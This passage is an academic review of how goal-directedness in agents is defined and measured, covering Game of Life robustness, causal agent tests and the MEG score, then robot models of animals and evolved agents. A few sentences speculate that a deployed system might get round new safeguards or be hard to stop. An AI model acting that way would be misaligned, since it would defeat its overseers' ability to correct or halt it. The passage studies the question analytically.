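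They represent the agent as a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings as another pattern c, the context. Writing c(p) means pasting p into c, along with a border of dead cells one cell wide. A property P is a set of boards, and a run of the game achieves P if it reaches one of them. Their definition of robustness is then:

p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P.

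The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. A pattern p is retargetable for a set of goals if there is one set of contexts C such that, for each goal P in the set, some small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for P within C.

Their main example of robustness is the eater, a small stable pattern. A glider, a pattern that travels diagonally across the board, can crash into an eater and vanish, after which the eater regains its shape. The eater is therefore robust for "nothing on the board but the eater" within a set of contexts containing suitable gliders. Their example of retargetability is a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders into one quarter of the board. Rotating the gun by 90 degrees makes it fire into a different quarter.

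The block, the simplest stable pattern, shows how much these definitions leave open. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to Flint's bottle cap and say that it isn't an optimising system. A block is four live cells in a square. Each has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so nothing changes. A stray live cell several squares away has no neighbours, so it dies at the next step and leaves only the block. The same happens with any number of strays, provided they are far enough apart. The block is therefore robust for the single board "nothing but the block" within an infinite set of contexts, which looks like a large basin and a tiny target.

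Krakovna and Kumar came across this problem. They originally thought the empty board was an optimising system, because scattered cells die out and leave it empty. They then realised that every finite pattern would qualify for the same reason, and corrected the text.

The block recovers from some kinds of damage but not others. If one of its cells is deleted, the other three have two live neighbours each and survive, and the empty corner has exactly three, so it comes back to life and the block is restored in one step. If two cells are deleted, the remaining pair dies. If a live cell is added touching one corner, the block turns into a different stable shape, called a boat. The formal definition doesn't cover any of this damage, because a context can alter only what lies beyond the border.

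So whether the block is an optimising system depends on which disturbances count and on how one compares the sizes of the basin and the target. Krakovna and Kumar leave size undefined, since they find none of the options they mention (counting boards, counting live cells and measuring complexity) clearly right. Counting is at least possible in such a small world. Baltieri (2023), in *A history of studies of agency*, describes a study in which Randall Beer applied all 2²⁴ possible disturbances, about 16.8 million, to a glider in each of its two basic forms. Roughly 95% of the disturbances destroyed the glider in one form and 99% in the other.

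Krakovna and Kumar also suspect that there is a tradeoff between robustness and retargetability. A pattern that works as a computer is easy to retarget because changing its input changes what it will produce, but this also means it isn't robust to surroundings that alter its input. The thermostat has the same weakness, since anyone who can reach its dial can change its target temperature.

### Changing what an action does

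*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas a plumber trying to block the pipe would choose a bigger rock.

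They test this on a mouse like ours, except that the floor is icy. With probability 0.75, the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left.

The experimenter then intervenes in one of two ways. She can move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and an agent switches to the left. Or she can leave the cheese where it was and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. This also swaps the chances, so the mouse should switch to the left.

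A switch isn't quite enough, because the mouse might respond to a change for reasons unrelated to what its choice achieves. The experimenter therefore repeats the test after disconnecting the choice from its effects, for instance by putting the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse had been adapting to get cheese, it now has no reason to adapt. A similar test can distinguish what the mouse wants from what it merely uses to get it. If the mouse gets cheese equally often on either square and stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, then it had wanted to be on a particular square only for the cheese.

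Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to thermostats. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls below 20°C, the thermostat still switches the heater on, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. It hasn't adapted to the change, so under the definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies that reinforcement learning produces. The policy is fixed once training ends, so it isn't an agent, though the training process is. They regard it as a discovery that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

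Like the thermostat, Vehicle 2b isn't an agent under this definition. If someone swaps the wires to its wheels, it drives away from the lamp until its battery runs out. The bacterium is harder to classify. It will swim towards a chemical that fits its receptors but doesn't feed it, and only natural selection, over many generations, could change that. But if its propulsion drove it backwards, it would still reach the food, because it would still keep going whenever the concentration rose. Unlike the vehicle, the bacterium can cope with a change in what its actions do, but it does so with the policy it already has. The definition requires the policy to change, so the bacterium isn't an agent either.

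This shows how much depends on the distinction between changing a policy and following one that covers more situations. Kenton and colleagues make this distinction with two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese in a single trial. Each has a "mechanism" variable that sets how it depends on the others, such as the slipperiness of the ice or the mouse's policy. In a later paper, which introduces the measure described below, some of the same researchers point out that the procedure finds an agent in a diagram of the mouse that includes mechanism variables, but not in a diagram of the same mouse that leaves them out. A reader commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* makes the related complaint that people can change their whole way of deciding in response to one event, so in their case the two kinds of variable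 are not clearly separate.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition and breaks it into three conditions. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes. The thermostat meets only the first condition. This version is stricter than the original, because a mouse that relearns which way to go by trial and error, without representing what either choice leads to, would pass the test with the ice but fail the second condition.

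### Scoring the mouse

The definitions so far all separate goal-directed systems from other systems, though Flint's also allows for degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a numerical measure of goal-directedness. It starts from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and it measures how much this helps.

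An observer first picks a decision, such as the mouse's turn, and a utility function U, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. She then imagines a family of agents that pursue U with every possible degree of success, from perfect to hopeless, and that are otherwise as random as they can be. She finds the member of the family that best predicts the real system. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better that member predicts the system than blind guessing does:

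MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is the policy of an imagined agent. The sum runs over the decisions D, Pa_D is what the system has observed when it makes decision D, and |D| is the number of options in that decision. E_π is an average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, an imagined agent in situation s chooses option d with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d in s). The agent's competence is set by β. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it picks the best option.

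Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best predictor is an imagined agent that does the same, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's move is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Assigning each of the two options a probability of 0.5 gives ln 0.5 = −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. One that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

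A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that worse-than-random performance could get a negative score instead. Without that adjustment, Vehicle 2a, which flees from the lamp, gets the same score for directedness towards the lamp as Vehicle 2b.

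The bacterium gets a surprisingly low score. Suppose that in each tenth of a second it keeps swimming with probability 0.95 if the concentration of food is rising and 0.90 if it is falling, and otherwise tumbles. Suppose also that the two situations are equally common, and that swimming on is worth +1 when the concentration is rising and −1 when it is falling, while tumbling is worth 0. An imagined food-seeker with these values swims on when the concentration is rising exactly as often as it tumbles when the concentration is falling. The bacterium makes the better choice 95% of the time when the concentration is rising but only 10% of the time when it is falling, or 52.5% overall, which gives it a score of about 0.001 nats per decision.

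Any single movement of the bacterium is therefore almost no evidence that it is seeking food, but over ten minutes, or 6,000 such decisions, the evidence adds up to about 7.5 nats. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score this way, as the weight of evidence for a goal over pure chance. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so a raw score for a long task isn't comparable with one for a short task.

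Random errors can also reduce an agent's score for the goal it is pursuing by more than one might expect, making it look as if it has a different goal. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that usually made the best move but sometimes moved at random. When 10% of moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for a utility function that their algorithm had found. This is probably because the imagined agents seldom make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, such as stepping off the cliff, whereas random moves are made regardless of how much reward they lose.

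### Where the verdicts differ

Verdicts in italics in the table are the authors' own, for the same system or a very similar one. The others come from applying the definitions as described above. The last column shows the score for a single choice between two options.

| System | Feedback | Optimising system | Agent, by the causal test | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | no, passive | *yes, weakly* | no | 0.69 |
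| Thermostat | yes | yes, with its room and heater | *no, unless one includes its design* | 0.69 |
| Vehicle 2b | *yes* | yes | no, unless one includes its design | 0.69 |
| Bacterium | *yes* | yes, on average | no, unless one includes its evolution | about 0.001 |
| Mouse, 90% accurate | yes, though perhaps without continuous feedback | yes, if it can try again | *yes, if it learns* | 0.37 |

The marble gets a perfect score if an observer treats its direction of movement as a decision and its closeness to the centre as the utility, because its movement is then always the best choice. The formula doesn't restrict which variables she chooses, so she could score the rock in the pipe the same way. If rocks came in ten sizes and only one blocked the flow, the rock would score ln 10, or about 2.3. MEG measures how well a goal would explain the behaviour, and the observer has to notice for herself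 that gravity also explains the marble's movement.

The reversed heater shows the difference between the last two columns. Kenton and colleagues use it to show that the thermostat isn't an agent. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives the thermostat a score of 0.69 with either heater, even though reversing the heater changes its choices from always right to always wrong. Even if the formula gave failure a negative sign, an observer would have to run the experiment with the reversed heater to find out that the thermostat fails. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as the main drawback of their measure, which shows how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions where the system was observed. They suggest calculating it under interventions as well.

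The other verdicts on the thermostat differ because the definitions apply to different things. Flint considers the room, heater and thermostat together, while Kenton and colleagues consider the thermostat alone or with its designers. People who disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal may be talking about different objects, so it helps to check this first.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, offer a definition that conflicts with MEG more directly. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. They propose that a machine is an agent if one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about such a problem and its behaviour as a solution to it. They note that even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences hidden parts of the world. Under MacDermott and colleagues' MEG,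 a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. A machine with no outputs could therefore have beliefs and "actions" under Biehl and Virgo's definition but no goal-directedness under MEG.

The mouse is the only system that does reasonably well in every column. This does little to support any of the definitions, since both causal papers use a mouse as their opening example and their definitions were presumably meant to count it as goal-directed.

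### What a marble can't settle

A single counterexample can refute a definition, as the empty board did, but only if people already agree about the case. Nearly everyone thinks a marble has no goals, so a definition that gives it one needs changing or explaining. People disagree about thermostats, so the thermostat doesn't refute either Kenton and colleagues' definition, which excludes it, or the feedback definition, which includes it.

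Small systems are better than large ones at exposing a definition's assumptions. The causal definition depends on separating a policy from its circumstances, which is hard to see until one applies it to a bacterium that swims backwards. An analysis of a large model would rely on the same assumption, but far fewer people would notice it because the model has billions of weights.

Which definition matters for advanced AI depends on the risk being considered. Suppose a company trains a system, freezes its weights and deploys it. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning, the frozen policy is generally not an agent. It could still do a great deal of harm, because it could carry out whatever it had learned in any situation that resembled its training. A measure of prediction such as MEG is more useful for assessing what a system will do in familiar conditions. The causal test is more relevant to whether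 the system will find a way round new safeguards, because a safeguard changes what the system's actions achieve.

Krakovna and Kumar end by asking whether robustness or retargetability should concern alignment researchers more, and they leave the question open. Robustness makes a system hard to stop, while retargetability makes it easy to correct but also to misuse. Studying patterns in the Game of Life can't settle which is worse, because that depends on what real AI systems are like and who controls them.

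### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of definition. Besides the mouse in a maze with no cheese, they imagine a mouse in a maze where a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. They doubt that MacDermott and colleagues' result about outcomes a system can't affect covers this case, because the mouse's movements do seem to lead to the black hole.

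The formula handles this case by giving the mouse a score of zero whatever it does, because every policy has the same expected utility and the most random of the imagined agents with that utility guesses blindly. But Rajcic and Søgaard's point still holds in another form. If the observer decides that what matters is the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69, though neither the mouse nor the black hole has changed.

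MacDermott and colleagues' own results support Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint that one can always describe a goal more finely. In the grid world with the cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was any of three squares, since reaching an easier goal is less impressive. But when the algorithm searched for a utility function itself, it still found one that scored 33.6, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a goal of "those squares only" fitted it better. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that, when every route to an outcome passes through some intermediate step, a system scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome, so the measure can't show that a mouse wants to be next to the cheese only in order to eat it.

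Interventions can answer some of these questions. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and an experimenter can test this by swapping the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' cuts can similarly distinguish means from ends. Some finer descriptions will always remain untested, but that is true of most claims about what something would do, including claims about people.

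A further objection concerns settings with more than one agent. Suppose two mice, A and B, are in the maze and can see what each other does. The best choice for each then depends on the other's policy. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the usual methods for solving such games become exponentially harder as the number of decisions grows. One reply is to treat B as part of A's surroundings, since MacDermott and colleagues' method only requires the observer to run different policies for A and record the results. This works if B's policy is fixed. If B adjusts to A, though, each hypothetical version of A would face a different B, and it isn't clear which B the comparison should use. The objection matters for AI systems that deal with people and with each other.

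Rajcic and Søgaard also object to methods that look inside the system, such as Xu and Rivera's proposal to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. They object partly because they tried and failed to read a network's task from its weights. They also argue that different systems, or even different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so what a classifier learns from some examples may not apply to others. Their other argument is that part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it represents cheese. They also cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that the brain activity of mice doing a task tracked their progress towards a goal, whatever the goal was.

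The yellow-seeking mouse is a good reason not to rely on internal evidence alone, but a weaker reason to think there is nothing to find inside the mouse. An experimenter who discovered that the mouse represented "yellow" could put a yellow sponge in the maze, and would learn something about the mouse's goal that watching it eat cheese had not revealed.

The researchers who devised the measures accept much of Rajcic and Søgaard's view that a score shows only how well a model fits a system. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score reflects the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, and that a low score needn't mean there is no goal. But a result can depend on the choice of variables without being a matter of taste. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference,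 and once the frame is agreed, a claim about the speed can be right or wrong. Similarly, anyone who scores the 90% mouse using its turn and the cheese as variables will get 0.37. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that such measures are useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold.

Their alternative is to run many agents together in a realistic simulation and watch how goal-directed behaviour develops under different constraints, without first defining a goal or looking for one inside the agents. They suggest studying features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. People's uses of AI agents keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic today may soon be out of date, which they acknowledge is a strong argument against this approach. Simulation would help with the two mice, since nobody has to solve the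 game to watch it, but it may still require someone to specify goals. An observer who calls a simulated agent persistent has to say what it persists in doing, which means choosing an outcome, as MacDermott and colleagues ask her to do.

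## What robots built to explain animals have shown

Some robot builders have tried to explain how a real animal does something, which is a more ambitious aim than testing definitions. It is also a harder test of the synthetic method, because the animal may turn out to work differently from the robot.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

Around 1950, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built a series of three-wheeled robots, known as tortoises because of their shells. The first two were Elmer and Elsie. Walter wanted to find out how much complexity and independence he could get from very few parts with many connections between them. Husbands's *Never Mind the Iguana, What About the Tortoise?* describes a robot with a light sensor, a touch sensor, separate motors for driving and steering, and two artificial neurons made from electronic valves.

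The light sensor turned with the front wheel, so it always pointed where the robot was about to go. In the dark, the drive motor ran slowly and the steering motor kept turning, which sent the robot round in loops while the sensor scanned the room. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the drive motor sped up, so the robot headed for the lamp. If the light became too bright, the steering motor started again and the robot veered away. When the shell hit something, it closed a contact that made the circuit oscillate, and the robot alternately pushed and turned until it was free.

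A low battery made the robot tortoise's circuit less sensitive to light. The bright lamp in its hutch then no longer repelled it, so it could drive in and recharge. The tortoise had no component for measuring the battery or storing the hutch's position, though an observer might say that it got hungry and went home.

Later builders have reproduced the basic behaviour. Owen Holland made working replicas in the 1990s, and Dawson and colleagues built a LEGO version to try to repeat Walter's observations. Much of the original evidence consists of film and time-lapse photographs, which *W. Grey Walter and his Tortoises* (cyberne1, 2011) catalogues. Because a photograph records a single occasion, it can't show how reliably a robot behaved that way.

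Walter's report of self-recognition is the most doubtful. Each tortoise carried a small lamp that went out whenever its sensor received enough light. In front of a mirror, the robot would head for its lamp's reflection, the lamp would go out, and the robot would start steering again, which turned the lamp back on. Walter described the resulting jig and suggested that biologists might take the same behaviour in an animal as evidence of self-awareness. But the sensor couldn't distinguish the robot's own lamp from any other light. The jig could also have happened because the shell was touching the mirror, which would set off the robot's response to obstacles. Neither explanation involves recognition, and covering the lamp would help to separate them.

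In 1951, Walter described a more elaborate robot that could learn a conditioned reflex, as Pavlov's dogs did. He modelled neither design on a particular species, and he wrote that any closer comparison with living creatures would be conjecture. Husbands argues that the tortoises nevertheless showed that complex behaviour doesn't require large numbers of neurons, although most people then believed it did.

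### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who was influenced by Walter, turned a similar observation into a way of designing robots. Most mobile robots of the time followed a fixed sequence of sensing their surroundings, building a model of them, planning a route and then moving. In the mid-1980s, Brooks began dividing the work into layers instead, a design he called the subsumption architecture. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. A higher layer can alter or override the signals of a lower one, but the lower layer otherwise keeps running.

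Dawson and colleagues programmed their LEGO tortoise this way and watched it after adding each level. Level 0 makes the robot drive. Level 1 adds steering, so it explores. Level 2 measures the light around the robot and uses the reading to change what the lower levels do. Level 3 deals with obstacles.

Suppose the finished robot is driving towards a lamp and hits a box. Level 3 takes over the motors until the robot is clear, while Level 2 continues to read the light. Level 2 then steers the robot towards the lamp again. The robot doesn't need to remember where the lamp is, because it can still sense the light. But if the box hides the lamp, the robot goes back to exploring and may never find it again. A robot that had stored the lamp's position could drive round the box.

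Brooks drew a much broader conclusion from robots of this kind. In his 1991 essay *Intelligence without Representation*, he argued that explicit models of the world get in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world itself as its model. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied that he doubted the approach would extend to tasks where the relevant facts can't be sensed. Brooks's own laboratory soon provided a partial answer. Its robot Toto, built by Maja Matarić, could find its way back to places in an office. It still used a map of landmarks to do this, though the map was spread across many small behaviours rather than held in one central model.

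Brooks acknowledged in the 1991 essay that he didn't know how many layers a robot could have before they interfered with one another, or how complex its behaviour could become without a central model. Ten years later, he conceded in *Nature* that neither AI nor artificial life had produced anything that could pass for a living organism for more than an instant. He thought the models might have the wrong settings, be too simple, have too little computing power, or lack something nobody had yet imagined.

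### A robot that finds a singing cricket

Brooks mainly wanted to build robots that worked, whereas Barbara Webb built her four-neuron robot to test the hypothesis that one simple mechanism lets a female cricket both recognise a male's song and locate it. A male *Gryllus bimaculatus* cricket sings in chirps of about four 20-millisecond pulses at 4.7 kHz. Females approach songs with the right pulse rate and ignore others.

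The design of the robot's ears helped it tell which side a sound came from. Webb and Reeve's *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour* describes two microphones 18 mm apart, connected by a circuit that imitates the air tubes between a cricket's ears. The circuit delays the signal from each microphone by 53 microseconds and subtracts it from the signal at the other. Sound from directly on the left also takes about 53 microseconds to travel from the left microphone to the right. On the left side, the two signals are therefore 106 microseconds apart, which is half a cycle at 4.7 kHz. One peaks as the other dips, so subtracting them doubles the signal. On the right side, the two delays are equal, so the signals cancel.

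At 9.4 kHz, 106 microseconds is a whole cycle, so the signals cancel on both sides. The ears therefore work best near the frequency of the male's song. When the experimenters played songs at two frequencies, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kHz, although it had no separate filter for frequency.

*Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, by Webb and Harrison, explains how the four neurons steer the robot. Each ear excites an auditory neuron, which excites a motor neuron on the same side and blocks the equivalent connection on the other side. A louder sound makes an auditory neuron fire sooner, so the side with the louder sound fires first and controls the turn.

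The connections also weaken quickly with use and recover only during a gap in the sound. If the pulses come too fast, there are no gaps and the motor neuron stops receiving useful input. If they come too slowly, the effect of one fades before the next arrives. The motor neuron reaches its firing threshold only when the rate is about right, so the robot selects songs by pulse rate without a separate step for recognising the right song.

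Webb and her colleagues tested this by letting the robot turn on the spot, like a cricket on a treadmill, and playing sounds with nine different intervals between the starts of successive pulses. The robot tracked sounds with intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, and did best between 34 and 50. It ignored sounds with intervals of 18 milliseconds or of 66 and above. Crickets show a similar preference, centred on about 42 milliseconds.

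The robot also reproduced behaviour that biologists had taken as evidence of a separate mechanism for recognising songs. If a song comes from directly overhead, a cricket moves as though tracking it, even though the sound gives no direction. If a continuous tone is then added on one side, the cricket turns away from the tone. The robot did both. Small differences between its two ears made it turn under the overhead speaker, and the tone masked the song's rhythm on the nearer side, so the robot turned towards the other side. When two speakers played the same song, the robot went to the louder one, although nobody had designed it to choose between songs.

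Webb and Harrison claimed only that the evidence so far didn't require a more complex explanation.

### What crickets do instead

The hypothesis can be tested by playing identical songs from both sides, with one starting slightly earlier. If the hypothesis is right, the auditory neuron on the side of the earlier song should fire first, and the animal should turn that way.

Biologists tested 11 female crickets walking on a lightweight ball that recorded their steering, and played songs from both sides with one slightly ahead of the other. With a lead of 4 milliseconds, the crickets steered about a quarter as much as they did towards a song from one side alone. Leads of 6 and 12 milliseconds had no significant effect, and with a lead of 2 milliseconds the crickets turned slightly towards the later song. In a similar test of loudness, making one side 10 decibels louder produced about three quarters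 of the steering seen with a song from one side alone. Webb and Reeve accept that the crickets did not behave as the timing model predicted.

The ball also recorded turns that were too fast for older treadmills to pick up. When sound pulses alternated between left and right, the crickets steered back and forth, responding to each pulse within about 60 milliseconds. They couldn't have been checking the pulse rate before each turn, because a single pulse has no rate. They even steered towards chirps with the wrong rate if these came in the middle of a normal song. Webb and Reeve conclude that a fast reflex steers the cricket towards sounds, while a separate, slower process recognises the song and controls how strongly the reflex acts for the next few seconds.

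Webb and Reeve rebuilt the robot's network to match. Its auditory neurons now had a direct route to the motors, which a "gate" neuron normally blocked. When the robot's pattern filter detected the right song, it inhibited the gate neuron and opened the route. The new robot responded to individual pulses and, after hearing a proper song, also to the wrong chirps. But it approached the sound in smooth curves, whereas a freely walking cricket moves in fairly straight stretches with pauses and sharp turns. Webb and Reeve also couldn't reproduce the timing of the cricket's responses with plausible settings for the connections between neurons.

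Recordings from cricket brains later suggested a different pattern filter from the robot's. Hedwig (2016), in *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets*, describes a small circuit in which one neuron is inhibited during each pulse and then rebounds, peaking about 40 milliseconds later. This delayed signal reaches another neuron that also receives the song directly. If the next pulse arrives at the right moment, the two signals coincide and the neuron responds 2.3 times as strongly as to a single pulse, which is enough to make a further neuron fire. The robot's filter relied instead on connections that weaken with repeated use. Both filters select roughly the same songs, so the similarity between the robot's and the cricket's preferences could not show which filter the cricket used.

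### Physical robots and simulations

Webb's robots heard real sound in real rooms. Webb and Harrison see this as an advantage over simulation, because a programmer simulating the surroundings may leave out something that matters. *Virtually Impossible*, by Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, cites a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom also saw a significant "reality gap" between simulators and the world.

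Webb and Harrison put the four-neuron network on a larger robot and added a visual reflex, which insects use to correct accidental turns. The reflex also corrected the robot's deliberate turns, steering it back away from the sound. Switching the reflex off during each turn towards the sound solved the problem. The reflex still didn't significantly shorten the robot's path, because the robot drove straight anyway. The benefit became clear only when they made the left motor run 20% faster than the right. Without the reflex, the robot then reached the speaker in only half of ten trials, but with it, the paths looked much like those with balanced motors.

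A simulation could have revealed the conflict between the two reflexes if it included what the robot would see as it turned. Its designer might also have assumed uneven motors from the start, since most crickets on treadmills veer to one side. Echoes are easier to overlook, and they seem to have caused the large robot's two failures in its first 22 trials, before the experimenters added the reflex.

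Real hardware can also introduce errors. Webb and Reeve attribute some of the difference between the robot's path and the cricket's to the robot's wider turning circle. And a working robot doesn't prove that its builder is right about the animal. The timing hypothesis worked well with real sound and motors, and only an experiment on crickets showed that it was wrong.

### When a robot explains an animal

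In *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, Webb (2001) argues that the builder of a robot that models an animal should identify the animal and the question, say which parts of the robot correspond to which parts of the animal, and compare the results with the animal's behaviour. Webb judges the match in behaviour separately from the match in mechanism, since a robot can do well on one and badly on the other. By these standards, much of the work that followed Brooks doesn't count as modelling animals, because its builders didn't seriously compare their robots with animals.

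A match in behaviour can leave the mechanism unknown, just as two gearboxes with different gears can have the same output. Kugele and colleagues give the example of an animation of a pocket watch, which couldn't predict what would happen if someone tightened the real watch's hairspring. To test a model properly, its builder has to derive a prediction from it that she didn't use in its design, then check that prediction on the target.

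Builders of other robots have shown how easy it is to stop before checking whether the animal works the same way. One robot that navigated in the Sahara had sensors modelled on the ones desert ants use to detect polarised light. Biologists had proposed that the ant turns in a full circle to find the strongest signal, but the robot's builders found it much more efficient to work out direction from all the sensors at once. That is a good reason to look for this faster method in ants, but not evidence that they use it.

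A robot based on the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, used a model that required cells that respond to walls at a particular distance and direction. The model's designers predicted that rats would have such cells. Webb noted in 2001 that nobody had confirmed this, but in 2009 neuroscientists reported finding them in the subiculum, a neighbouring region. This evidence supports the model, though the robot itself showed only that a system with such cells could navigate.

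### The dispute over invented animals

Many builders study the behaviour of an "animat", an artificial animal that isn't modelled on a particular species and may correspond to nothing in nature. Webb (2009), in *Animals Versus Animats*, asked why they didn't model a real animal instead. She argued that work on animats can be relevant to biology only if it eventually makes some claim about the mechanisms of real animals. In her view, inventing the animal often looks like a convenient way to postpone testing that claim indefinitely. Her main example was an agent by Randall Beer that distinguished objects by shape.

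Husbands replied that Beer had never offered his agent as a serious model of perception. Beer described it as a warm-up exercise for developing methods of analysis. A simple invented agent suits that purpose because a real animal would add complications. Husbands also defended invented animals as existence proofs, since a counterexample doesn't have to resemble any species. His main example was Walter's tortoises. Bullock (2009) also thought Webb had assumed too quickly that a model with implications for perception must make empirical claims about animals.

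Husbands' most interesting example is his own work on nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals between brain cells. In 2000, he and his colleagues published an abstract model of how the gas spreads, using invented neurons and what little data they had. Experimenters then contacted them, puzzled that brains contain meshes of very fine fibres that release the gas even though each fibre is too thin to send much of a signal. A further model showed that many fine fibres could produce a strong signal together, and in 2008 other researchers found experimental evidence of this kind of combined signalling.

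This supports Husbands' view that a useful model can begin without a specific target. It also supports Webb's view of what makes a model relevant to biology, because the evidence for the explanation came from experiments on real tissue. Husbands adds that biologists evidently consider abstract models relevant, since leading journals publish them, but publication shows only that biologists find the models interesting, not that the models are right.

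Other replies fall between these positions. Seth (2009), in *Don't throw the baby iguana out with the bathwater*, agrees that modelling particular animals is valuable but says models can be biologically relevant in many other ways. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, accept Webb's point that talk of "synthesis" as something new has sometimes obscured the fact that these researchers are building models. *Some virtues of modeling with both hands* sides with Webb, arguing that a builder who considers only behaviour may describe a mechanism that no real organism uses. The cricket's pattern filter is an example of this danger, even though Webb had studied the animal's neurons closely.

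Webb argues that general principles may emerge from studying particular species, in response to the argument that invented animals might reveal principles common to many species. Research on crickets offers some support for Webb's view. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* (2021) models the circuit found in *Gryllus bimaculatus* and reports that the model can produce the different song preferences seen across cricket species.

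### A verdict on each case

Walter's tortoises are an existence proof that two artificial neurons, in a suitable body, can produce exploration, attraction to light and escape from obstacles. They don't explain any particular animal, and Walter didn't say that they did. Their mirror dance doesn't show that such a machine can recognise itself, and it doesn't explain self-recognition.

Brooks's robots are also an existence proof that a machine can move around and pursue simple ends without a central model of the world. Someone who sees a robot reach a lamp therefore can't infer that it has one. Brooks claimed more than this, but his robots didn't settle whether more demanding behaviour requires such a model.

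Webb's four-neuron robot is an existence proof that a system can select and approach the right song without a separate recogniser. It failed as an explanation of crickets, which don't work that way. The revised robot is a tested explanation with partial support. Its division between fast steering and slower recognition fits the cricket, but the idea came from experiments on crickets, so the robot's success in reproducing those experiments is only weak confirmation. Its pattern filter appears to be wrong. Evidence for the real filter came from electrodes in the cricket's brain, which revealed a circuit resembling one that biologists had proposed in the 1980s, before Webb built her first robot.

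## What evolved and self-organising agents have shown

Barbara Webb chose every neuron in her cricket robots, so she always knew which mechanism she was testing. Many researchers in artificial life instead leave that choice to selection. Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who organised the field's first workshop in 1987, pointed out that biologists had only one example of life to study, life on Earth. He wanted researchers to build others to investigate "life as it could be". *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes researchers who now apply the same idea to minds and machines.

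Selection suits this aim because the experimenter doesn't have to work out a behaviour's mechanism in advance, as a designer would. She only needs a way to score what the agent does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) calls this scoring rule a fitness function and compares the process to horse breeding. Some experimenters write no such rule and instead let programs compete for something scarce, such as memory or processing time.

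### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

In *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, Beer (2002) proposed studying "frictionless brains", much as physicists reason about frictionless planes. Simulation made it possible to study an agent's nervous system, body and surroundings together, which nobody could then do with a living animal. Beer evolved agents to perform the simplest tasks that would still interest people who study cognition, and he called such behaviour minimally cognitive.

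In his best-known task, an agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper by Fitzpatrick, describes the agent as a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the floor of an arena 400 units wide and 275 high. One object at a time falls towards it, either a circle 30 units across or a diamond with sides of 30 units. Seven sensors fan upwards, up to 30 degrees either side of vertical, and each measures the distance to whatever is in its path.

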